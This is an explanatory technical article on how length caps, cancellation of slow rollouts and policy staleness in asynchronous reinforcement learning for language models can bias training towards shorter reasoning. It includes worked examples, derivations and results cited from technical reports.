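# How rollout truncation and policy staleness in asynchronous RL shape learned behaviour

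## How does large-scale reinforcement learning on language models work, and which shortcuts does it take?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a language model on its own attempts at tasks. The model writes an attempt, a checker scores it, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. Developers apply RL after a model has learned to predict text, mainly to improve its reasoning, programming and use of tools such as a terminal or a web browser. One complete attempt, including all its reasoning and tool use, is called a rollout.

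Generating rollouts takes up most of the time in many training runs, and a few rollouts take far longer than the rest. Developers therefore stop rollouts that grow too long, abandon slow ones once enough others have finished, and train on rollouts generated by an older version of the model. These shortcuts save a lot of time, but they mostly affect long rollouts, in which a model works on a problem for tens of thousands of tokens or through many rounds of tool use. As a result, they might unintentionally teach the model to deliberate less.

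### One training step

The model is a policy, meaning that it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) given the text so far. Each weight update creates a new version of the policy. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes training as a loop. The current policy generates several rollouts for every prompt in a batch. A checker scores them, for instance by comparing a final answer with the correct one or by running tests on a program. The trainer converts the scores into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each rollout did than a baseline, and uses them to update the weights. It then sends the new weights to the machines that generate rollouts, and the loop starts again.

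The rule behind the update is the policy gradient. A policy $\pi$ gives a rollout $y$ on a prompt $x$ the probability $\pi(y \mid x)$, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Training tries to raise the expected reward $J$, whose gradient is

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[ R(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) \right].$$

The term $\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$ is the direction to move the weights to make this rollout more probable, and the reward $R$ sets how far to move. In practice, trainers replace $R$ with the advantage, which is $R$ minus a baseline, because a suitable baseline makes the estimate less noisy without changing its average. The update makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The subscript under the expectation means that the average runs over the rollouts the current policy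 would generate, including slow ones.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older method, estimates the baseline with a second neural network. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) needs no such network, since it compares each rollout with the others on the same prompt:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

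Suppose a model writes eight rollouts on one hard problem and two of them reach the right answer, one after 9,000 tokens and the other after 80,000. Correct rollouts earn 1 and wrong ones 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each correct rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and each of the six wrong ones −0.58. Every token in a rollout shares its advantage, which means that the update also reinforces the false starts in a correct solution. (Some implementations then divide by the length of the response, a choice with consequences of its own for how much a model writes.)

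If all eight had been right, or all eight wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group. DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, drops such groups and samples extra prompts to fill the batch. In *ARC*, Zhang, Wo and colleagues (2026) ran a standard configuration of this kind, which generated 445.0 million tokens but delivered only 149.4 million to training.

### Why the slowest rollout sets the pace

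The same paper reports rollout lengths that Zhang and colleagues recorded in production training. At a representative step, the median rollout was 13,400 tokens long and the 90th percentile was 69,400. The shortest rollout had 104 tokens, and 1.3% of rollouts reached the 100,000-token limit. The longest 10% of rollouts contained 34.1% of all tokens, while the shortest 80% contained 42.5%.

In a synchronous design, the update cannot begin until every rollout for that step is complete. With lengths like these, that nearly always means waiting for a rollout to reach the 100,000-token limit. If 1.3% of rollouts reach the limit, a batch of 256 independent rollouts has a more than 96% chance of containing at least one that does. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because rollouts on the same prompt tend to have similar lengths. The typical rollout finishes early and sits idle for most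 of the step.

Adding hardware has limited benefit because a model generates tokens one at a time, so a single rollout cannot be split among machines the way a batch can. Graphics processors (GPUs) are efficient only when they generate many sequences in parallel, and fewer sequences remain on each GPU as the short rollouts finish. Better scheduling also has limited benefit. When Zhang and colleagues replayed a production trace with the exact length of every rollout known in advance, the best ordering was only 1.22 times as fast as first come, first served.

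The waits can last hours. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026), a survey of 16 open-source RL libraries, estimates that a model with 32 billion parameters needs about 3.7 hours to write 512 rollouts of 32,000 tokens each on one H100 GPU, and about 28 minutes on eight. Gholipour and colleagues cite measurements in which writing rollouts takes from roughly 70% to over 90% of the time in a synchronous step, though their own measurements, on shorter responses, were 49% and 58%.

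Tool use can lengthen rollouts further, because a rollout may have to wait for a program to run. When the company Reflection trained its Beam model, the median rollout took about 12 minutes and roughly 2% took more than an hour (Reflection Team, *Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). In about one training step out of five, at least one contributing rollout had taken more than six hours. A strictly synchronous run would have had to wait for those rollouts to finish before updating the model.

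### Writing and training at the same time

Even the conventional loop usually trains on some old data. To keep the GPUs busy, developers generate enough rollouts for several updates at once, then perform the updates one after another. If there are eight updates, the policy is seven versions newer than the one that generated the data by the time the last update begins. The version that generated the data is called the behaviour policy, and the number of updates between it and the current policy is called the policy lag, or staleness.

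In an asynchronous design, this lag is normal. One pool of GPUs generates rollouts continuously while another trains. Finished rollouts go into a buffer, and the trainer takes a batch whenever enough have accumulated. In the mildest form, which *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid et al., 2025) explains, the first pool generates the second batch with the original weights while the trainer is still using the first batch to compute new ones. From then on, each batch comes from weights that are one version old by the time the trainer uses it.

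Asynchronous systems must also handle rollouts that are half written when new weights arrive. Most large runs now use in-flight weight updates, a method that two systems established in 2025. AReaL (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) interrupts every unfinished rollout, loads the new weights, recomputes the model's internal record of the text so far and continues from the same token. PipelineRL (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) pauses only briefly to receive the weights, then continues the sequences in progress. In both systems, a rollout can begin under one version of the model and end under another. AReaL reached up to 2.77 times the training speed of synchronous systems on the same number of GPUs, and PipelineRL trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics about twice as fast as the conventional loop.

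With in-flight updates, a rollout's earliest tokens are always its stalest, and the longer the rollout, the staler they get. Piché and colleagues calculate the maximum lag by dividing the longest time a rollout takes to generate by the time between updates, then rounding up. If updates came every five minutes (an invented figure), the first token of a 12-minute rollout would be three versions old when the rollout finished, and the first token of a six-hour rollout would be 72 versions old. Any time the finished rollout then spends in the buffer adds to its staleness. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) calls these two components generation staleness and waiting staleness, and only the first necessarily grows with the length of the rollout.

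Current systems implement this scheme in different ways. Beam's developers send out new weights after every update, let unfinished rollouts continue, and record which version generated each token. The tokens they train on are on average five versions old. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) describes a controller that halts generation at a safe boundary, replaces the weights, and resumes the saved partial rollouts. By contrast, the system in *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets each machine finish its current small batch before loading new weights, so that no rollout mixes versions.

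Developers also disagree about how much lag to allow. *Motif 3* (2026) sets the limit at one update. Fu and colleagues allowed four for programming and eight for mathematics, and they enforce the limit at the entrance to the loop: the system refuses to start new rollouts when generation has run too far ahead of training. Formally, with $N$ rollouts generated so far, a batch size of $B$, a current version number $i$ and a permitted staleness of $\eta$, it requires

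$$\lfloor (N-1)/B \rfloor \le i + \eta.$$

Setting $\eta$ to zero brings back synchronous training.

### Where the shortcuts act

Each shortcut interferes with a different part of the policy gradient, and the group of eight rollouts from above makes the differences visible.

A length cap limits the tokens, turns or time that a rollout may use. Any harm it does comes at scoring, because a truncated rollout has no final answer for the checker to approve and is usually scored as a failure. In Beam, for example, a rollout that exhausts its token budget stops and earns nothing for correctness. With a cap of 64,000 tokens in the example, the 80,000-token solution scores 0 instead of 1, and its advantage drops from +1.73 to −0.38. The update then makes its first 64,000 tokens less likely, even though they were leading to a correct answer. The 9,000-token solution is now the only success, so its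 advantage rises to +2.65.

Cancelling a slow rollout removes it before scoring, so it never reaches training. Beam's developers also do this, under a separate rule that sets a deadline for each type of task, discards the rollouts that miss it, and keeps a group if enough of its members have finished. In the example, seven rollouts would remain, the short solution would have an advantage of +2.45, and the long one would have no influence. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a milder method that needs no deadline. A batch goes to the trainer as soon as the number of finished rollouts reaches a threshold, and slower ones wait for a later batch.

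Training on stale rollouts affects the policy update but leaves the group's rewards and advantages unchanged. Because one or more older policies generated the text, the update averages over their distribution rather than the current policy's. The usual correction is to weight each token by an importance ratio, which is its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it (the behaviour policy).

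Some systems filter out the stalest data at the buffer, after rollouts are written and before they are used in an update. Senghaas and colleagues discard any rollout generated by more than a set number of policy versions. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a filter based on the fraction of a rollout's tokens that are recent enough. The optional filter in *TeleChat to Xing4* removes a whole group when one member is too old. Under that rule, if the 80,000-token solution in the example exceeded the limit, the other seven rollouts would also be discarded and the model would learn nothing from the problem.

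Within a single group, a cap or a cancellation can replace the positive training signal for a long solution with a negative one, or with none. Whether a model trained on millions of rollouts ends up deliberating less depends on how often long rollouts succeed where short ones on the same problem fail, how many long rollouts meet a limit, and whether a model under pressure to shorten its output drops useful reasoning or only padding. The direction of the effect is not obvious in advance, since some very long rollouts are loops that no one would want to reinforce.

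*Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses when asynchronous training converges, assuming that a rollout's delay does not systematically affect which data come back. The analysis explicitly excludes systems that filter by completion time, through timeouts or limits on delay, because these "can favor shorter responses and introduce length bias". Beam's deadlines filter by completion time, so the analysis does not cover them. Researchers therefore have to measure whether such filtering changes which behaviour training reinforces.

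## Does training on the rollouts that finish first favour short answers and easy tasks?

Training on the rollouts that finish first favours short answers and easy tasks at the start of a run. This over-representation of quick rollouts is called finishing-order bias, and whether it lasts depends on what happens to the slow rollouts. If the system keeps them and trains on them later, their shortage is temporary and very small over a whole run, but if the system cancels them, the shortage is permanent. The two cases are easy to confuse because their first batches can look the same.

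### How the shortage arises and fades

Suppose a system has 128 slots, each running one rollout, and starts a new task whenever a slot becomes free. Half the tasks take one minute and half take ten. The trainer takes a batch as soon as 64 rollouts have finished.

After one minute the 64 short tasks finish, so the first batch contains no long ones. The system refills the free slots with 32 short tasks and 32 long ones. A minute later those 32 short tasks finish, then 16 more, then 8, because long tasks occupy more and more of the slots. The second batch is also almost entirely short. At minute ten the original 64 long tasks finish together and make up the whole third batch. Later batches swing less and less between mostly short and mostly long, settling near an even mix over the next hour or two. Real tasks vary more in duration than these, which would smooth out the swings sooner.

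In the long run, tasks finish in the same proportion as they start. That can seem wrong to anyone looking at the machines, because long tasks stay in their slots ten times as long as short ones and so fill most of them:

$$\frac{0.5 \times 10}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 10} \approx 91\%.$$

About 116 of the 128 running rollouts are long, but half of those that finish in any given period are short. The only long rollouts the trainer is missing are those still in progress. There are never more than 128 of these, so the shortfall stays below two batches however long the run lasts. After 1,000 batches, it is less than 0.2% of all the rollouts used.

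That small total understates the effect in one respect, because the shortage falls on the first updates, which change the model that generates all later rollouts. The shortage can also recur when a run restarts with empty slots, or when rollouts grow longer during training, because the backlog of unfinished rollouts then grows too.

An even mix also depends on how the system chooses new tasks. In the example, it draws them at random from the whole pool. If it instead reserved 64 slots for short tasks and 64 for long ones, the short slots would finish 64 rollouts a minute and the long slots 6.4. Long rollouts would then permanently make up only 9% of the training data, even if the system never cancelled any.

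### What cancelling does to the update

Suppose the system starts 128 tasks, trains on the first 64 to finish, cancels the rest and begins again. Every batch contains only short tasks, so even after 1,000 steps the model has not trained on any long ones.

Real systems cancel a much smaller share. If the system started 70 tasks for a batch of 64, all 35 short ones and 29 of the 35 long ones would reach training, so the long share would fall only from 50% to 45%. The loss is more severe when long tasks are rare. If only 8% of tasks were long, the same rule would remove nearly all of them, because it always cancels the slowest 8.6%.

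These figures concern which tasks reach training. When a system makes several attempts at one task and cancels the slow ones, the effect on the policy is less obvious. Let $k(y)$ be 1 if the system keeps rollout $y$ and 0 if it cancels it, and let the baseline $b$ be the average reward of the kept rollouts. The expected update is then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[k(y)\,\bigl(R(y)-b\bigr)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\right] = P(\text{kept})\;\nabla\,\mathbb{E}\left[R \mid \text{kept}\right].$$

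The left side is the difference of two terms. The term with $R$ is the gradient of $\mathbb{E}[kR]$, and the term with $b$ is $b$ times the gradient of $P(\text{kept})$. Since $b = \mathbb{E}[kR]/P(\text{kept})$, their difference equals the right side by the quotient rule. The result is exact for a fixed deadline and an update that does not divide by the standard deviation. It is an approximation for a race, in which the cutoff depends on how fast the other rollouts are.

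The right side is the success rate among rollouts that finish in time. Training optimises only that rate, so missed deadlines don't count against the model. Cancelling slow rollouts therefore puts no direct pressure on the model to be brief, but it does prevent the model from learning from them.

If a model makes quick and slow attempts at a hard problem equally often, and quick ones succeed 20% of the time and slow ones 60%, the average reward over all attempts is 0.4. Slow attempts then have an average advantage of +0.2 and quick ones −0.2 (before any division by the standard deviation), so the update moves the model towards slow work. If the system cancels all the slow attempts, the baseline falls to 0.2 and the quick attempts have an average advantage of zero. On average, the update then favours neither quick nor slow work, and the model does not learn that slow attempts succeed more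 often.

The effect reverses if the slow attempts were mostly loops that never reached an answer. A full update would have made such loops less likely, and cancelling them prevents that correction. So the direction of the effect depends on whether slow rollouts succeed more or less often than quick ones on the same task.

### Evidence from a run that cancelled its slowest rollouts

*T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest record of rollout cancellation in a large run. It describes training a 122-billion-parameter model at Tencent to carry out tasks in a Linux terminal, some of which need hundreds of commands. The scheduler launches 560 rollouts, accepts the first 512 to finish and cancels the rest. In one measured step, it cancelled 48 of 561.

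In T1, each task gets only one rollout per step, so cancelling a rollout removes its task from the batch. The bias therefore mainly affects which tasks the model practises. Yang and colleagues chose this design partly because of slow rollouts. With GRPO, a group of attempts at the same task has to wait for its slowest member, and cancelling that member damages the comparison. They therefore used PPO, which can work with a single attempt.

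Yang and colleagues call the result "a mild bias against the longest trials". They report that the cancelled rollouts come disproportionately from the hardest families of tasks. They say their limitations section measures the bias, but it gives no figure.

A rough calculation suggests that "mild" may be an understatement. In Zhang and colleagues' production run, the longest tenth of rollouts held about a third of all tokens. If lengths in T1 were spread the same way, and if the slowest rollouts were also the longest, cancelling the slowest 8.6% of rollouts would remove around 30% of the tokens that the model generated.

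The other calculation estimates how many of the T1 run's 15,000 tasks the model never trained on in three passes over the data. If chance alone decided which rollouts the scheduler cancelled, only about nine tasks would miss all three passes. If the same tasks were the slowest every time, nearly 1,300 would. The actual number must lie between these, and logging cancellations by task would show it. Yang and colleagues point out that their monitoring hid the lost rollouts because it counted completed batches, and every batch was full.

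Rollouts nevertheless grew longer during the run. The average number of tool calls per rollout doubled, from 10.4 to about 20.7, and the average length rose from 11,500 tokens to roughly 18,000. Both averages levelled off after step 60.

This fits the derivation above, in which cancelling applies no direct pressure to be brief. It also fits the cancellation rule, which depends on relative speed. If every rollout took twice as long, the scheduler would still cancel the same share (though T1 also limits each attempt to one hour). The reward also encouraged longer rollouts, because it counted how many of a task's tests the model passed, which made extra work worthwhile. In earlier experiments with a smaller model, it had led to uncontrolled growth in the number of turns. Without a matching run that kept every rollout, we can't tell whether T1's number of turns would have grown further.

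The results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 terminal tasks that the model had not trained on, are suggestive at most. Reinforcement learning raised the share of tasks solved from 49.4% to 64.0% overall and from 58% to 78% on tasks of medium difficulty, but only from 30% to 33% on hard ones. Many of the remaining failures ran to hundreds of turns and then timed out. Yang and colleagues connect these failures with cancellation and write that "the long tail is being paid for twice", once in training and once in evaluation. They may be right, but hard tasks tend to improve least under any training method, and the comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

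### What other developers report

Other developers describe the temporary form of the bias. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, notes that short sequences finish first and dominate the initial batches of an asynchronous run. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* describes the same startup problem and warns that a model trained on such batches could learn a spurious link between response length and reward.

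The third account, MiniMax's *Forge* (2026), describes the system that trained the company's M2.5 model. Its rollouts take anywhere from seconds to hours. MiniMax reports that a scheduler that always takes the first finished rollout gets short, easy tasks early and clusters of hard ones later, and that this shift makes the gradient oscillate. The worked example produces the same sequence, with two short batches followed by a long one.

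DeepSeek's engineers saw something similar when they tried different ways of starting new prompts. Their first design launched several extra batches at the beginning and added one full batch after each update, and the training metrics oscillated severely. They then tried starting a new prompt whenever a whole group had finished, but slow rollouts within a group delayed the next prompt. The final design counts finished rollouts regardless of their group and starts the next prompt once there are enough free places for all its attempts. Starting prompts steadily prevents large numbers of similar tasks from finishing together.

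These reports are consistent with one another and with the arithmetic, so there is little reason to doubt that the early skew occurs. They are weaker evidence of how it affects a model. When presenting their remedies, none of the three developers reports a matching run without them or shows how much the early batches changed the length of the model's later answers. Oscillating metrics are a sign of unstable training, but they don't show that the model has developed a lasting preference for short work.

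Other parts of the training would also make such a preference hard to trace. DeepSeek's reward includes a penalty on reasoning tokens, which is larger when the prompt asks for less effort. MiniMax's reward includes a bonus for finishing quickly, partly to encourage the model to run tools in parallel (*The MiniMax-M2 Series*, 2026). If either company's models began producing shorter outputs, the reward would be an obvious possible cause.

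### Does even coverage of tasks rule out a length bias?

One team checked for a skew and found almost none. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes a model trained to write machine-learning programs, which a sandbox runs and scores. The model makes 16 attempts at each prompt. An asynchronous worker launches each group of 16 attempts independently and queues it for the trainer once the whole group is complete. Over 40 matched steps, this cut the average step time from 97.0 minutes to 50.8.

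The developers recognised that the queue might favour tasks that finish quickly or fail immediately, so in two runs they counted how often each task reached training. Every count was within two steps of the median. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 1.56% in one run and 2.06% in the other.

This is good evidence about the system they built, and it agrees with the worked example. When a queue keeps every group, its shortfall of slow tasks can be no larger than the number of groups still running. The result does not apply to a system such as T1, which discards slow rollouts.

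A count of tasks also cannot detect a length bias within a task. If a system made 16 attempts at every task and kept the 12 fastest, each task would appear equally often and the coefficient of variation would be zero, but the slowest quarter of attempts at each task would be missing. Frontis-MA1 avoids this problem because a group enters the queue only when all 16 attempts are complete.

A rollout's finishing time depends on how much the model reasons, the tools it uses and how busy the machines are. Frontis-MA1 limits responses to 24,576 tokens, and its developers attribute the waiting to slow jobs in the sandbox. A rollout there may finish late because the program it wrote takes a long time to train a classifier, even if the model reasoned only briefly. To find out whether a scheduler disfavours longer reasoning, developers would have to compare the token counts of kept and delayed rollouts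 on the same task. The Frontis-MA1 analysis of task balance does not include this comparison.

### Keeping rollouts close to their starting order

The simplest fix is to train on rollouts in the order they started, which is called first in, first out. But one slow rollout at the head of the queue then blocks everything behind it. Forge uses a compromise called windowed first in, first out.

1. The scheduler places the rollouts in a queue of length $N$ in the order in which they started.
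2. The trainer may take finished rollouts only from a window of $W$ places, which begins at the oldest rollout that it has not yet taken.
3. Within the window it takes whatever has finished, in any order.
4. A finished rollout beyond the window has to wait.
5. The window moves forward only when the trainer takes the rollout at its head.

MiniMax gives $W = 0.3N$ as an example. With the 128 rollouts from above, the window covers about 38 places. After one minute, around 19 short rollouts inside the window have finished and are available. The other 45 short rollouts have also finished but lie outside it, so the trainer cannot fill a batch of 64. The first update is delayed from minute one to minute ten, when the long rollouts at the front finish and the window moves on. About half of the first batch then consists of long rollouts.

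The rule guarantees that at most $W-1$ rollouts that started later can overtake any given one. With a window of one place, the system strictly follows the starting order, and with a window as long as the queue, it takes whatever finishes first. But if the rollout at the head takes six hours, as some of Beam's did, the trainer can use up the rest of the window and must then wait, while finished rollouts outside the window grow staler.

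*The MiniMax-M2 Series* states that a window of $0.3N$ keeps the data close to their original order and substantially reduces idle time. The paper does not report measurements of either effect or compare models trained with different windows.

*DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies a window to versions of the model instead of places in a queue. The system, built at Meituan, runs several versions of the policy at once on different groups of machines. It starts more rollouts than a batch needs and begins training as soon as enough have finished. The slow ones continue under the version that started them and join a later batch, so no rollout mixes text from different versions. The system allows at most $K$ versions at a time and retires the oldest only after all its rollouts have gone to training, so no slow rollout is lost.

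An old version soon has only a few rollouts left, which leaves its machines mostly idle. DORA therefore keeps reassigning machines between versions and moves unfinished rollouts along with the stored computation they need. When Hu and colleagues switched off this reassignment on a 560-billion-parameter model, generating the rollouts took 2.30 times as long as in ordinary synchronous training. With reassignment on, in a test on a smaller model, the management overhead was about 4% and the system processed 2.12 times as many tokens per second as a synchronous one. A very slow rollout can still hold up the window, because the oldest version cannot be retired until that rollout finishes.

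To test whether DORA harms learning, Hu and colleagues tracked the average training reward over 100 steps with $K = 3$. DORA's reward stayed close to the synchronous baseline. A system that trains on data one step old and one that continues partial rollouts under new weights both ended with lower rewards.

This supports the claim that a system can wait for slow rollouts without losing reward. Hu and colleagues also claim that discarding the longest rollouts causes catastrophic damage, but their main experiments do not test this stronger claim because none of the baselines discards any. T1 is some evidence against it, since that run cancelled roughly one rollout in twelve and still improved by almost 15 percentage points. The cancellations may still have hurt its performance somewhat on the hardest tasks.

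### Balancing the first batches

Upstage, the developer of Solar Open 2, fixes the startup problem by generating $N$ batches' worth of rollouts before the first update, which gives slow ones time to finish. For each batch, its system then sorts the stored rollouts by length, divides them into bins and draws one from every bin. Within a bin, it takes the stalest rollout first because that one is closest to expiring.

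In the worked example, waiting for two batches would not help, since the first two contain almost only short rollouts. Waiting for four would take about 11 minutes, and 96 of the 256 stored rollouts would be long. With a batch of 64, the bins would hold four rollouts each, and the first batch would contain 24 long ones, or 37.5%, which is much better than none but still less than half. The bins make each batch resemble the store, but they cannot supply long rollouts that have not yet finished. The wait therefore has to be several times as long as a slow rollout. Everything generated during the wait comes from the untrained starting version and grows staler as the updates begin.

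DeepSeek's engineers discard some of the short rollouts that finish early, until the mix of lengths has settled. This wastes little work, because short rollouts take little time to generate. By minute ten of the example, 128 short rollouts and 64 long ones have finished. To make a first batch with equal numbers of each, the system could keep 32 short and 32 long rollouts, save the other 32 long ones for the next batch, and discard the other 96 short ones. Those 96 took one minute each, which is 7.5% of the 1,280 minutes of slot time used so far. The discarding has to stop once the mix has settled, or it would bias training towards long rollouts.

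Their other tool is a limit on how many rollouts from each dataset can run at once. It also controls the mix after startup, but equal limits on a fast and a slow dataset produce the 9% share of long work calculated earlier. To get equal numbers of finished rollouts in the example, the slow dataset needs about 116 slots and the fast one 12, in proportion to how long their tasks take. If training changes those durations, the limits have to change too. Because the limits apply to whole datasets, they don't correct the skew between short and long attempts at the same problem. DeepSeek says only that they mitigate the skew indirectly.

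### Giving slow work its own batches

*RollPacker* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reduces the time that machines in a synchronous system spend waiting for slow rollouts. Its scheduler groups the prompts that lead to very long responses into a few dedicated rounds, so that most rounds contain only short responses and finish quickly.

Hu and colleagues, who developed a competing system, place RollPacker among the methods that launch more rollouts than they need and drop the long ones. Their description leaves out what happens to the prompts afterwards. If an abandoned prompt returns in a later round where the model can finish its answer, the task stays in the training data and the system loses only the computation spent on the first attempt. The selection can still favour short answers within each task. If the quick rounds launch spare attempts at each prompt and keep the fastest, the training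 data will lack the slow attempts at ordinary problems, even if the system retains the hardest problems.

Separate rounds also make the batches uneven by design, with many batches of short rollouts and an occasional batch of long ones. In *SortedRL*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) deliberately order rollouts by length, train on the short ones first, and report better results than with a conventional schedule, although by MiniMax's account such uneven batches should cause trouble. *SortedRL* describes the ordering as a small curriculum that moves from shorter work to longer.

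The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A schedule that goes from short to long and then starts again covers the full range of lengths in every cycle, so the model still trains on long rollouts, only later in the cycle. Forge's engineers described a drift over a much larger queue, in which the model might make many updates on easy tasks before reaching hard ones. How long a cycle lasts could matter more than whether the batches within it are mixed.

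Sorting also changes when the updates happen. Short rollouts reach the trainer without waiting for the slowest rollout in a mixed batch, so they are fresher and the machines spend less time idle. SortedRL's gains could come from that freshness, from the ordering, or from both. Hu and colleagues also list SortedRL among the methods that drop long rollouts. If it does so in some configurations, its results would suggest that a model can tolerate losing some long rollouts on the mathematics and logic problems in those experiments, where one response is the whole rollout, but they would be weak evidence about terminal tasks that run for hours. An experiment could isolate the effect of ordering by training two models on the same stored rollouts, one in sorted batches and one in shuffled batches, with the same number of updates and the same policy lag.

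## What does a model learn when long rollouts are cut off and scored as failures?

The model learns to finish within the length cap. Unlike cancelling slow rollouts, scoring truncated ones as failures directly pressures the model to be brief. The effect on accuracy depends on whether the model cuts repetition or a slower method that works better.

### What the capped reward optimises

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Efficient Reasoning*, write the capped reward as a product of two conditions: the answer must be correct, and the rollout must be no longer than the limit. If $R$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the cap is $L$ tokens, training maximises

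$$J_L = \mathbb{E}\left[R \cdot \mathbf{1}(|y| \le L)\right] = P(|y| \le L)\;\mathbb{E}\left[R \mid |y| \le L\right].$$

When rollouts that hit a length cap are scored as failures, the expected reward is the chance of finishing multiplied by the success rate among finished rollouts. The model can therefore also raise its reward by stopping sooner. If unfinished rollouts are cancelled instead, only the success rate among finished rollouts counts. A limit on time or on an agent's turns has the same effect as a length cap.

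Suppose a model has two methods for a type of problem and uses each half the time. The short method always finishes and succeeds in 50% of attempts. The long method would succeed in 80% without a cap, but 40% of its attempts overrun the cap, whether or not they were heading for a correct answer. If overruns are scored as failures, its measured success rate is 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%, so training favours the short method even though the long one's uncapped success rate is 30 percentage points higher. If the system cancelled the overruns instead, the remaining long attempts would have an average advantage of +0.19 and the short ones −0.11, so the update would still favour the long method.

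Under the cap, training only slightly favours the short method, which scores 50% against the long method's 48%. It much more strongly favours long-method attempts that finish, which have an average advantage of +0.31, over those that overrun, which average −0.49. The model therefore gains most by carrying out the long method in fewer tokens. If accuracy didn't fall, training would favour the long method once its overrun rate dropped from 40% to below 37.5%. At a 10% overrun rate, the long method would score 72%.

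The example also assumes that attempts that overrun are as likely to be right as those that finish. If all the long method's wrong attempts were ones that overran, every attempt that finished would be correct. The method would then score 60% and stay ahead despite the cap.

### How much correct work lies beyond a cap?

The case for caps is that many very long rollouts would fail anyway. *Re²* (2026) compares 128 responses to each problem and finds that the longer ones typically follow an early mistake, such as choosing the wrong approach, and that the model rarely recovers from it. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) reports that accuracy improved as responses grew longer during training, but that the model also filled some of the added length with repetition. These findings are compatible because a model may need longer responses as it learns to solve harder problems, even if its longest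 attempt at any one problem usually fails.

In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) measured what different length limits would remove. They took 6,000 finished reasoning traces by Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The traces were 100 attempts at each of 60 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students. The researchers then deleted every trace longer than a given number of words and calculated the accuracy of the rest.

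| Word limit | Accuracy, AIME 2024 | Accuracy, AIME 2025 | Traces removed, both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2% | 64.5% | 0% |
| 16,000 | 76.4% | 66.2% | 13.2% |
| 12,000 | 80.6% | 71.7% | 34.3% |
| 10,000 | 82.9% | 68.0% | 44.3% |
| 8,000 | 71.9% | 54.4% | 55.7% |
| 5,000 | 45.7% | 35.9% | 78.3% |
| 2,000 | 10.0% | 6.7% | 99.8% |

Moderate limits help because wrong traces tend to be longer. On the 2024 problems, the median correct trace had 5,752 words and the median wrong one had 14,898. Tight limits sharply reduce accuracy, apparently because they leave some problems with no traces. The two accuracies at the 2,000-word limit equal three and two problems out of 30, which suggests that such problems are scored as zero.

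This experiment filters finished traces and does not train a model. The filter ignores the traces it deletes, whereas a training cap would score them as failures. At 12,000 words, 29.9% of the 2024 traces are over the limit, so even if every remaining trace were correct, the success rate under a cap would be 70.1%, below the 73.2% without a limit. A 5,000-word cap would fail more than half of the correct traces. The sweep is good evidence that long traces are more often wrong, but it does not show that training with a moderate cap would improve a model.

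The best limit also depends on the model. When Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi repeated the analysis on the 2024 problems with the newer Qwen3.5-9B, a 12,000-word limit lowered accuracy from 93.3% to 80.0%. That model's correct traces had a median length of 9,432 words.

### What happened when researchers trained with tight caps

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, used caps to shorten answers. They used GRPO under three different caps to train DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had learned to reason from the outputs of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. They tested the resulting models on four sets of mathematics problems, including AIME and the easier MATH500.

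| Training cap (tokens) | Average response (tokens) | Average accuracy | MATH500 | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10,177 | 56.9% | 83.9% | 28.9% |
| 8,192 | 2,915 | 55.3% | 81.8% | 24.8% |
| 6,144 | 2,009 | 52.3% | 80.9% | 20.2% |
| 4,096 | 1,646 | 49.4% | 77.7% | 19.2% |

The loosest cap cut token use by 71% and lowered accuracy by an average of 1.6 percentage points, with the largest drop on the hardest test. With the tightest cap, the model lost about a third of its AIME accuracy but only 7% of its MATH500 accuracy. Before training, more than 75% of its AIME responses exceeded 8,192 tokens, compared with 15% on MATH500. The model also shortened its answers far more than the cap required. After training with a cap of 8,192 tokens, its AIME responses averaged 4,465 tokens.

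Liu, Zhou and colleagues explain the loss by treating truncation as one kind of length reward. They write the total reward as

$$\hat{R}(x,y) = C(y) + \lambda(y)\,S(y),$$

where $C$ rewards correctness, $S$ rewards suitable length, and $\lambda$ controls when the length reward applies. Most methods keep $C$ as the ordinary reward for a correct answer and add something for brevity. Truncation sets $C$ to zero and $\lambda$ to one. $S$ is then the ordinary reward if the response fits within the limit, and the penalty for a wrong answer if it does not. A long correct response therefore scores the same as a wrong one.

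Their alternative, Laser, lets responses run to 16,384 tokens, gives every correct one its normal reward, and adds a bonus of 0.5 to correct responses shorter than a target such as 4,096 tokens. If wrong answers get zero, the short method in the example would score 0.75 and the long one 1.04. The bonus still favours short correct answers over long correct ones, but the short method no longer scores higher than the long one. A version that adjusts the target to the difficulty of the problem raised AIME accuracy by 6.1 percentage points over the original model with 63% fewer tokens.

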